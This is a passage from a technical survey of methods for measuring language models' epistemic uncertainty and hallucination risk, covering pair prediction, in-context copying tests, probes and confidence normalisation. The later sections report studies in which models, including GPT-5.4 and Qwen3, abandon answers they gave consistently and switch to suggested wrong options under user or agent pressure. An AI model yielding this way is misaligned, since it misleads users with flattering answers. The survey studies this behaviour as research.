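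The confidence $C$ limits how often the model gives an answer that no expert would give, which Johnson and colleagues call a statistical hallucination. The hallucination rate is at most $1 - C$, averaged over the answers the model gives. To see why, let $Z$ be the true probability of $y$ for a random question in the group. Then $p_1$ is $E[Z]$ and $p_2$ is $E[Z^2]/E[Z]$, and Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's) gives

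$$P(Z = 0) \le 1 - \frac{E[Z]^2}{E[Z^2]} = 1 - C$$

The two sides are equal when $Z$ is either zero or one fixed positive number. This was true of "That is 7", which has a 90% chance of being false and a $C$ of 0.1. For the coins in the bag, heads is always possible, so the true rate of false statements is zero while the bound is 0.39. In realistic writing, a model may also be unsure how experts phrase their answers, which lowers $C$ and makes the bound overestimate the true rate.

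A system can use the bound to decide when to answer. If it gives only answers with $1 - C$ below 0.05, at most 5% of the answers it gives will be hallucinations. It can sample answers until one passes, or search for the most probable answer that passes. The bound holds for any method of choosing answers that depends on the question only through the model's predictions.

However, the guarantee covers what the experts would say, and the experts may be wrong. If every expert gives the same wrong date for a battle, a model that has learned this date will give that date a confidence of 1.

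### Images that people label differently

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. Some images are ambiguous to people, while others are clear to them but hard for the model. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high only for images that are hard for the model.

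The many labels make it possible to estimate the true probabilities, and so to check the variance a model reports. The researchers sorted the predictions into 100 equal bins by reported variance and compared the average variance in each bin with the average squared error of the predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_2 = \sum_{m=1}^{100} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Bigl|\,\overline{V}(B_m) - \overline{(\hat p - p)^2}(B_m)\Bigr|$$

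They then multiplied the result by the number of classes. This second-order calibration error is like ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), but it compares variance with squared error instead of confidence with accuracy.

They also made a harder version of the task by splitting every class into three arbitrary subclasses and scrambling the central pixels of every image in the same way. The split adds aleatoric uncertainty because it makes the labels more random. The scrambling makes the images harder to learn but loses no information, since it is reversible, so it adds epistemic uncertainty.

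| Method | $\mathrm{ECE}_2$ | Reported variance | Actual squared error | $\mathrm{ECE}_2$, harder | Reported variance, harder | Actual squared error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all uncertainty treated as epistemic | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
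| Pair prediction | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that estimates uncertainty in its last layer. Epinet and evidential deep learning also had higher second-order errors than pair prediction. All the methods used the same training labels, and pair prediction with SNGP matched the ensemble's accuracy of 94.9%.

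The ensemble's variance was the same on both versions of the task, although its squared error nearly tripled. Models in an ensemble can make similar predictions because they all miss the same pattern. Johnson and colleagues showed this on a simple curve that varies rapidly in one region. An ensemble trained on 25,000 inputs, with two answers for each, failed to fit the rapid variation, but its uncertainty estimate there was still low. Pair prediction also fitted that region poorly, but its uncertainty estimate reflected the error.

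When the researchers only scrambled the images, the single network in the first row had a slightly lower error than pair prediction without SNGP (0.051 against 0.056). Most of the uncertainty was then epistemic, so assuming that all of it was epistemic did little harm. When they only split the classes, the same assumption gave an error of 0.540, against 0.010 for pair prediction.

The pair-prediction networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to the training loss to discourage this.

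### Statements about the digits of π

To test the method on language, Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi". A program wrote the training answers by choosing at random among true statements, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that is the number 6". Early digits appeared far more often in training than later ones, so the model learned the early digits and had to guess the later ones.

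For digits it hadn't learned, the model usually invented a plausible statement for the first answer and then wrote a second that agreed with it. The method relies on this copying. The table gives the confidence of several statements about digit 2,506, which the model had not learned. The middle column gives the share of the ten possible digits that make each statement true.

| Statement | True for | $C$ |
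|---|---|---|
| "That's an even number" | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "It is spelled T H R E E" | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.1 | 0.25 |

A model that knows nothing about the digit should give each statement a confidence equal to the share in the middle column. The first four confidences are close to those shares, although the answer probabilities were all below 0.03. The confidence in "six" is too high unless the model had learned some reason to favour that digit. For digit 236, which the model had learned was 8, its confidence in "That's eight" was about 1.

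The researchers then drew 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits and grouped them by confidence. The share of false statements was usually a little below $1 - C$, as the theory predicts. The task suits the theory well because every statement has the same probability whenever it is true, which makes the bound close to exact.

Some confidences were above 1, which cannot happen in a model calibrated on pairs, and the largest were above 10,000. For instance, the model once wrote that digit 236 "is spelled with 8 letters", a rare slip since "eight" has five. With the slip as the first answer, the model in effect corrected itself by giving it an even lower probability as the second answer, so $C$ came out at about 15,000.

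Statements with a confidence $C$ between 1 and 2 were usually true, while those with very large values were usually false. Choosing the statements with the highest $C$ would therefore select some of the worst mistakes, so Johnson and colleagues kept those with $C$ closest to 1, whether above or below. When each method kept the same share of statements, this one had a similar or lower rate of false statements than selecting by answer probability, length-normalised probability or agreement among samples. The theorem doesn't justify this fix, because it applies only to calibrated models, for which $C$ never exceeds 1.

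### Crossing a frozen lake

The third experiment tested whether pair prediction can stop a model from imitating experts who know something it does not. On a small grid, a traveller can reach a goal by walking around a frozen lake or by crossing it. Crossing earns 20 points and walking around earns 19, but one of the lake's nine squares is unsafe. The experts always know which one and avoid it. The model, a transformer with 85 million parameters, sees the unsafe square in only half of the training examples.

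When the unsafe square is hidden, plain imitation leads to self-delusion, as in the example of the prize and the frog. The model picks a crossing at random and may step on that square.

In the paired data, both experts faced the same unsafe square. A first path across the lake therefore shows that its squares are safe, which makes a second path over the same squares more probable and lowers $C$. If all nine squares are equally likely to be unsafe, a path over three of them is safe two-thirds of the time, so the bound implies that $C$ is at most 0.67. A path around the lake is always safe, and seeing an expert take it reveals much less.

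Johnson and colleagues rejected every path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the unsafe square was hidden, only paths around the lake passed. When it was visible, the model crossed the lake as the experts did, although the strict threshold occasionally rejected a safe path. The model avoided the unsafe square even though its training data contained no examples of anyone stepping on it.

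### When the second answer depends on the first

Pair prediction treats any link between the two answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. This is valid only if the experts answered independently. The second expert may have read the first answer and repeated it, or replied only because the first answer was wrong. A model's revision also depends on its first draft.

Suppose that in 20% of the coin-flip training pairs the second flip copies the first, and the model learns this perfectly. For a coin known to be fair, $p_2$ is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, instead of 0.5. If the second flip is instead the opposite of the first in 20% of pairs, as happens with corrections, $p_2$ is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

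| Training pairs | $V$, fair coin | $C$, fair coin | $V$, unknown bias | $C$, unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 20% copied | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 20% reversed | −0.05 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

Copying makes it look as if the model hasn't learned a coin's bias when it has. Reversals hide what the model hasn't learned, halving the variance for the coin of unknown bias. If 39% of the pairs were reversed, that coin would get a variance of zero and a confidence of 1, the same scores as a fair coin with independent pairs.

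Copying lowers the confidence far more when each answer is improbable, as complete sentences usually are. Suppose experts word a correct answer in a certain way 1% of the time, and the model knows this. If just 1% of the second answers are copies, $p_2$ rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the confidence falls from 1 to 0.50. With 20% copies, it falls to 0.05. The effect of corrections doesn't depend on how probable the answer is. If 20% of the second answers avoid repeating the first, the confidence is 1.25 whenever the model knows the distribution.

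A confidence above 1 is an unreliable sign of corrections in the data. A calibrated model should never produce one from independent pairs, but the π experiment did. Corrections can also leave the confidence below 1, as with the coin of unknown bias, where reversals give 0.76. Copies don't produce this sign, because their effect looks the same as missing knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues require the two answers in each pair to be independent and say that the method may not apply otherwise. The simplest way to get independent answers is to ask two randomly chosen people separately. Their experiments used separate labels or answers that a program drew independently, so the results do not show how the method would perform on pairs collected from, say, online discussions.

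Two experts can share information and still answer independently in the required sense, as in the frozen lake example, where both knew which square was unsafe. The shared information counts as part of the question. If two doctors have read a patient's file and the model has not, their agreement reveals that the model is missing something.

### More than two answers per question

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of answers. They define a higher-order predictor as a model that predicts a distribution of possible true probabilities, such as "half the coins are at 0.9 and half at 0.1". The predictor is higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the actual mix of true probabilities among the inputs that receive the same prediction. The average entropy within the predicted mix then equals the average aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. This holds whatever the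 data look like, whereas the usual justification for Bayesian methods assumes that the correct model is among those considered.

No one can observe true probabilities directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use $k$ independent answers per question and call the corresponding property $k$th-order calibration. Ordinary calibration is the case $k = 1$, and pair prediction is $k = 2$. With yes-or-no answers, $k$ answers per question recover the first $k$ moments of the mix, which are the averages of $Z, Z^2, \dots, Z^k$. The upper bound on the distance from full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers per question.

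Pairs of answers can miss important differences. Suppose a second bag contains 32% coins that always land heads, 32% that never do and 36% that are fair. The probability of heads has mean 0.5 and variance 0.16 across these coins, as in the first bag, so pairs of flips have the same distribution and $C$ is again 0.61. But heads is impossible for 32% of these coins and for none in the first bag. Three flips per coin would not tell the bags apart either, but four would, since four heads in a row have a probability of 0.328 in the first bag and 0.343 in the second.

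Two answers are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if we measure uncertainty with the Brier entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is because the separation requires only the average and variance of $p$.

### The cost of collecting pairs

Most datasets have one answer per question, and some questions can't have more. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a patient's health outcome happens only once. Multiple answers are easier to get when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the large model can answer the same question repeatedly. But the scores then measure what the small model doesn't know about the large one, and any errors the large model makes consistently will look like knowledge.

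It may be enough to collect pairs for a smaller set of questions after training. Ahdritz and colleagues start with an ordinary calibrated model and group questions by its prediction. They then collect $k$ answers to a sample of questions in each group and use the observed mix of answers as the new prediction. By their formula, about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to get within an error of 0.1 with 95% probability if there are two possible answers, and about 8,200 are enough if there are ten. Free text has too many possible answers for this counting unless someone first sorts them into a few categories.

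Johnson and colleagues give another procedure for yes-or-no questions, which works even if the model is badly calibrated. Count yes as 1 and no as 0, and let $p$ be the model's probability of yes. For two independent answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average of

$$(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p)$$

equals the average squared error of $p$, although no one has seen the true probabilities. For the first bag of coins and a prediction of 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the flips match and −0.25 when they differ. Since 82% of the pairs match, the average is 0.25 × (0.82 − 0.18), or 0.16, as it should be. For fair coins, it is zero.

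The procedure uses these products to widen the model's error margins until they are reliable. The guarantee holds on average over randomly chosen questions, so the margins may be too narrow for some kinds of question and too wide for others. Johnson and colleagues used a million pairs in their illustration.

Two papers study related forms of calibration. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) considers yes-or-no predictors that report an average and a variance, and examines how well one can estimate and correct the second-order error of a perturbed version of such a predictor. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes epistemic calibration. Under this condition, if a model gives two sets of questions the same average probability but different variances, its average must be right for each set separately. Single answers are enough to check this, but a model can meet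 the condition while reporting the wrong variance, so the check does not replace testing with pairs of answers.

### Models that have not trained on pairs

The formulas for $V$ and $C$ need only two probabilities, so anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities could calculate them. But the theorems apply only if the model is calibrated at predicting two independent answers, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that. Internet documents contain quotations, reposts and corrections, so a repeated answer is often a copy. Attention also makes repeated tokens more probable, even when the model has learned the answer. Researchers have run similar repeated-answer tests on ready-made models, but $1 - C$ is not a bound on the hallucination rate of those models.

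Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers and fine-tuning an existing large model on them. They expect this to be easier than methods that require changing the model's architecture, but they did not test such fine-tuning. Their language experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data.

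## Testing how easily a model is swayed by a suggested answer

Pair prediction makes copying informative by training a model on independent pairs of answers. Ordinary models copy from the context without such training, and they may do so more readily when they don't know the answer. If so, one can probe what a model knows by suggesting an answer and measuring how much the suggestion alone raises the model's confidence in it. This increase is the model's suggestibility.

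### The in-context learning test

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm called the in-context learning test. The test classifies a model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic or aleatoric, and it works on any text, not just questions. It uses a document separator, a special token that marks the boundary between documents in the training data.

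1. Give the model a prompt $x$, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", and take its $k$ most probable next tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$ as candidates.
2. For each candidate, write a new prompt that contains a separator, the original prompt, the candidate, another separator and the original prompt again.
3. Run the model on each new prompt and calculate the entropy $H$ of its next-token probabilities.
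4. Take the lowest of these entropies as the score.

$$S(x) = \min_{i \le k} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \text{sep}, x, t_i, \text{sep}, x)\bigr)$$

A low score means that at least one suggestion made the model nearly certain, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

A model might give four continuations of "Vänern is the largest lake in" probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and give four continuations of "Vänern is" the same probabilities. The entropy is 1.97 bits in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the prompts. After reading "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", the model might give "Sweden" 0.94 and the other three countries 0.02 each, which lowers the entropy to 0.42 bits. After reading one continuation of "Vänern is", it might give that continuation 0.4 and the others 0.25, 0.175 and 0.175, which lowers the entropy only to 1.91 bits.

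The separator makes the suggestion look like a separate document. If the next token states a fact, other documents should contain the same fact, so one of them can be enough to predict the token. If many continuations are possible, the continuation in another document is little help in predicting this one.

A false suggestion can lower the entropy as much as a true one. If the model doesn't know where Vänern is, it may copy "Finland" just as readily as "Sweden". The test therefore indicates whether the model is missing a fact, but not what the fact is. Induction heads also complicate the test because they respond to the repeated prompt regardless of what the model knows. The test can work only if the model copies less when its uncertainty is aleatoric.

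### Fixed and random answer bits

Ahdritz and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions to find out whether it could learn to copy selectively. Each question was a string of bits, the first of which gave the question's type, and each answer was a single bit. For questions starting with 0, the researchers drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorise it. For questions starting with 1, they drew a new random answer every time. The training prompts included other questions with their answers, and sometimes the target question was among them.

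After training, the researchers tested the model on one question with a fixed answer and one with a random answer, choosing questions for which it gave both possible answers about equal probability. They then placed a copy of each question, with a suggested answer, before the original. The model adopted the suggested answer when the question had a fixed answer, even when the suggestion was wrong. When the answer was random, the model's probabilities did not change.

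This shows that a model can copy selectively, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The first bit labelled the kind of uncertainty, which ordinary text does not do, and the repeated questions rewarded copying only fixed answers.

### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They took tokens about which a small model was uncertain and ran the larger model on the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. They left out the cases in between.

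They used LLaMA, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ends. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two labels, with the small model's original entropy as the baseline.

| Small model | Larger model | Small model's entropy | Plain entropy | In-context learning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
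| 7B | 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 30B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Plain entropy does badly here partly because each comparison used only tokens within a narrow range of entropy. This restriction was used because the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated over all tokens. The test thus adds information to the entropy, but it makes many mistakes. With the 7B and 30B models, it classified 67% of tokens correctly when the two labels were equally common. If one uncertain token in ten were epistemic and the test were right 67% of the time on both kinds, only 18% of the tokens it flagged would be epistemic.

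The test outperformed plain entropy only when it used a separator. In a comparison using the 7B and 30B models, AUROC was 0.68 with a start-of-document marker, 0.62 with only an end-of-document marker, and 0.56 with no marker.

The choice of suggestion mattered less. Suggesting only the most probable candidate gave 0.65, so a single extra run gives most of the benefit. Suggesting random tokens still gave 0.61, so some of the signal comes from the model's tendency to copy at that point in the text, whether or not the suggested token is a plausible answer.

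The test failed on the Pythia models. The test's AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54 for versions with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, judged against the 12-billion version, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for plain entropy. The Pythia models tended to repeat the suggestion whatever the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the cause is how the training data marked document boundaries, since Pythia has a marker only for the end of a text, but they did not establish this.

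The test appears to have no published results on newer models. The drop to 0.61 when LLaMA 30B was the small model is a reason for caution about stronger models. The test requires access to token probabilities and control over the document markers, which the usual chat services don't provide.

### Probes that predict a larger model's certainty

A model may contain information about its uncertainty that its copying does not reveal. Ahdritz and colleagues looked for this information with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. They trained the probes on a small model's vectors to predict whether a larger model would be nearly certain of the next token. Once trained, the probes run on the small model alone.

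A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, reached an AUROC of 0.94 for LLaMA 7B judged against the 30B model, 0.93 for LLaMA 7B judged against the 65B model, and 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It reached 0.87 for Pythia 1.4B, so Pythia's internal vectors contained this information even though the copying test failed on that family.

The probes were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Those trained on Wikipedia for LLaMA 7B had an AUROC of about 0.8 on computer code and European Parliament proceedings, and 0.88 on text from a question-and-answer site, which still shows that they had learned more than the vocabulary of encyclopedia articles. The Pythia probe reached only 0.67 on code.

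The highest scores also depend on leaving out borderline tokens. When the researchers included them and set the boundary at 1 bit of entropy in the larger model, AUROC for LLaMA 7B fell to between 0.80 and 0.85. They also trained a network to predict the larger model's entropy directly and tested it without balancing the two kinds of token. The network was right about 70% of the tokens it predicted to be below 1 bit, but it found only 14% of the tokens that were actually below 1 bit.

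Errors in the larger model affect both the probes and the copying test. If the larger model doesn't know a fact either, the label is "aleatoric" even though the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. One of the copying test's apparent failures occurred on an article about Anastas Ngjela, cut off partway through what seems to be the date of his death. LLaMA 30B was uncertain how the date continued, so the label was aleatoric. The test indicated epistemic uncertainty, which was probably right.

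Memorisation causes the opposite error. If the larger model has memorised a passage that could have continued in many ways, it will be certain of the next word, and the label will be "epistemic". The researchers used recent articles to reduce this risk. The larger model can also be certain and wrong, so a probe that predicts its certainty does not predict whether an answer is true.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with prompts built from a database of facts. For example, only one country correctly completes "Stockholm is located in", while "Sweden is home to" has many right answers. However, they could not produce a varied enough set of prompts, and the models did not behave as expected on the ones they wrote.

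### Adding up confidence in rival answers

Suggestibility also affects the confidence a model reports when someone asks whether an answer is right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about the Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. These figures add up to 120%, although at most one of the dates can be right.

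Their correction assumes that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence by a factor $\beta$, and that this factor is about the same for all answers to one question. Let $f(c)$ be the reported confidence in answer $c$ and $g(c)$ the underlying confidence, so that $f(c) = \beta\,g(c)$. If the answers in a set $C$ exclude one another and cover every possibility, the underlying confidences must add up to 1. Therefore

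$$\sum_{c \in C} f(c) = \beta \sum_{c \in C} g(c) = \beta$$

The sum of the reported confidences thus gives $\beta$, and dividing by it recovers the underlying confidence.

The method generates rival answers, called distractors, from the model itself using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them. The model then rates each answer in a separate prompt. If it rated them all together, it could use arithmetic to make the ratings add up to 1, which would hide the inconsistency.

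Some distractors repeat one another or mean the same as the main answer. To avoid counting them in full, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a second, much smaller model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. For a main answer $c_0$ and distractors $C$, the normalised confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

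The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ is about 1/2 for each of two distractors that mean the same thing. The weight $w_{\text{contra}}$ is near 1 if the distractor contradicts the main answer and near 0 if the two are compatible. Because $\beta$ is never below 1, normalising can lower a confidence but cannot raise it.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. It answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00. The last column is the confidence multiplied by the two weights.

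| Answer | P(True) | $w_{\text{unique}}$ | $w_{\text{contra}}$ | Contribution to $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
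| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The unrounded figures add up to 5.91, so the normalised confidence in "A gun" is 1.00/5.91, or 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the model's answer was at least close. A low normalised confidence shows that the model was guessing, but its guess may still be correct.

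The example also shows that suggestibility varies between answers to the same question, contrary to the assumption of a single $\beta$, because the model accepted pickles but rejected honey and binoculars. The normalised confidence depends on how many distractors the method generates. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1 and the answers are mutually exclusive, the normalised confidence is 1/6 with five distractors and 1/11 with ten.

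### Results of normalising

Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked whether total confidence is higher when a model doesn't know the answer. They had Qwen3-8B rate ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. If a model can detect that it doesn't know the answer to a question, it should reject all ten, giving a total near 0. Many of the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong did have totals near 0, but others had very high totals. The mean and median totals were both higher for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, showed the same trend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

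Totals above 1 were also common on questions the model answered correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found similar excesses on multiple-choice questions.

The full method, DINCO, averages the normalised confidence with agreement among sampled answers. If "A gun" had an agreement of 0.67, its final confidence would be (0.67 + 0.17)/2, or 0.42. The two parts can differ considerably. In 408 of the 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was not the one it rated highest.

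The next table gives expected calibration error (ECE) followed by AUROC. The first five models answered trivia questions and the last two answered SimpleQA.

| Model | P(True) | Agreement | Normalised P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
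| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

AUROC is more informative than ECE here, because lowering an overconfident model's ratings usually reduces ECE anyway. Normalising raised AUROC in all seven models, so the total confidence contains information about which answers are wrong. In Qwen3-32B, normalising also increased ECE, probably because it lowered some justified confidence too far. Averaging with agreement then brought ECE below its original level.

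For Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO with five samples and five distractors. DINCO used about 32% more computation than agreement among ten samples. Without the weights for overlapping answers, normalising gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358, worse than that of unnormalised P(True).

DINCO also worked on individual claims in short biographies, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.433 to 0.076. On SimpleQA, however, the plain answer probability ranked answers slightly better than DINCO, with an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini, although its ECE was higher.

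DINCO was less useful without access to token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for a list of candidate answers and then for its percentage confidence in each. One question asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 2, but when asked about each number from 1 to 10 separately, it gave eight of them 100% and the other two 80%. Normalising improved the result by lowering its confidence in "2" to 0.10, since the right answer was 3. But over all the questions, DINCO's AUROC was 0.605, below the 0.644 of unnormalised P(True).

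### False beliefs that resist suggestion

A model that firmly holds a false belief can resist suggestion as well as one that knows the answer. Suppose a model is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives Sydney a confidence of 0.95 and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 0.02 each. These sum to 1.01, so normalising lowers the confidence in Sydney only to 0.94. Wang and Stengel-Eskin acknowledge that total confidence should look similar for right answers and confident misconceptions.

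The in-context learning test would not detect the error either, because it is designed to explain uncertainty already visible in the probabilities, and the model is nearly certain that "Sydney" comes next. Both methods can find questions on which a model has no settled answer, but they can't determine whether a settled answer is correct.

### Models that yield on what they know

A model trained to defer to users may abandon an answer it has learned, which looks like a lack of knowledge. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how often this happens in seven instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They sampled each model's answer to a multiple-choice question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and calculated the entropy of the answers. They then had the model answer once and asked it to choose between that answer and a new option, which was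 always wrong.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which models switched to the new option. "Consistent" means the model gave the same answer in every sample, and "varied" means it did not.

| Subject | Seven models, consistent | Seven models, varied | GPT-5.4, consistent | GPT-5.4, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
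| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Uncertain models were more suggestible on average, as the copying test assumes, but switching to the suggested answer would be a poor test of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 gave varied answers to only about 10% of the economics questions, so about 69% of its switches there were on questions it had always answered the same way. As a yes-or-no test of whether its answers varied, switching has an AUROC of 0.58 in economics and 0.51 in diagnosis. For Llama 3.3 70B in economics, the AUROC is 0.85, because it switched on 7.0% of the questions it had answered consistently and 77.2% of those where its answers had varied. A threshold that works for one model and subject may therefore be useless for another.

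Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched answers more often when they had already considered the suggested answer plausible, or when the prompt attributed it to an expert such as the attending physician. Suggestibility scores are therefore comparable only if the suggestions are equally plausible and attributed to the same kind of source.

Guo and colleagues call switching away from a consistent answer "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human feedback. They tested no base models, so their experiment does not show that this training is the cause. They also did not separate right first answers from wrong ones. An overconfident model can give the same answer 100 times without knowing much about the subject, so some of the apparent deference may be ignorance that repeated sampling did not detect.

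In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. On these questions, yielding to the suggestion was weak evidence that the model lacked the answer.

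Xu and colleagues argue that a model can repeat an isolated fact without understanding the subject well enough to defend it. To measure this, they also ask about related facts. If $p_0$ is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the shares for the related questions, the score is

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

For instance, a model that always answers the main question correctly but gets three related questions right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time scores 0.71. The researchers took the questions that the models had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one test of pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the high-scoring questions and 28.8 on the low-scoring ones. The reasoning version's accuracy fell by 11.3 and 22.6 points,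 respectively.

How well a model knows a subject partly explains its resistance to suggestion, but suggestions could sway even the best-supported answers. Calculating the score requires the correct answers to the main and related questions, so the score cannot directly assess an answer that nobody has checked.

Asking a model for its confidence can change how it responds to suggestion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models with lower initial confidence were persuaded more often in conversation. Asking the models to state their confidence along with their answers made them less resistant on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly.

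Asking the model again may give a cleaner measurement than giving it opposing advice. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiments, when the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, the rate of changed answers fell almost linearly as initial confidence rose ($R^2 = 0.93$ over groups of similar confidence). When the adviser disagreed, the relation was no longer linear.

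## Scoring the answer again without the text that inflated it

The suggestibility tests measure the model's confidence with an answer in its context. A more direct correction is to remove the text that may have inflated the confidence and score the same answer again. This is simple if the text is a document or an earlier conversation. It is harder if the answer's own tokens reveal the answer, as they do in models that read text in both directions.

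### What subtraction removes

For an answer $a$, a question $q$ and a context $c$, the effect of the context on the answer's score is

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid q, c) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

Liu and Chu's measure of entrainment has the same form. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the score with the context leaves $\log p(a \mid q)$, the score from the question alone, so the subtraction removes everything the context contributed, including real evidence.

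The table uses the earlier example of a question with ten possible answers and a document of a kind that names the right one 70% of the time. It gives invented probabilities for the answer the document names. The last column is the confidence justified by Bayes' rule.

| Document | Model beforehand | Question only | With document | $\Delta$ | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
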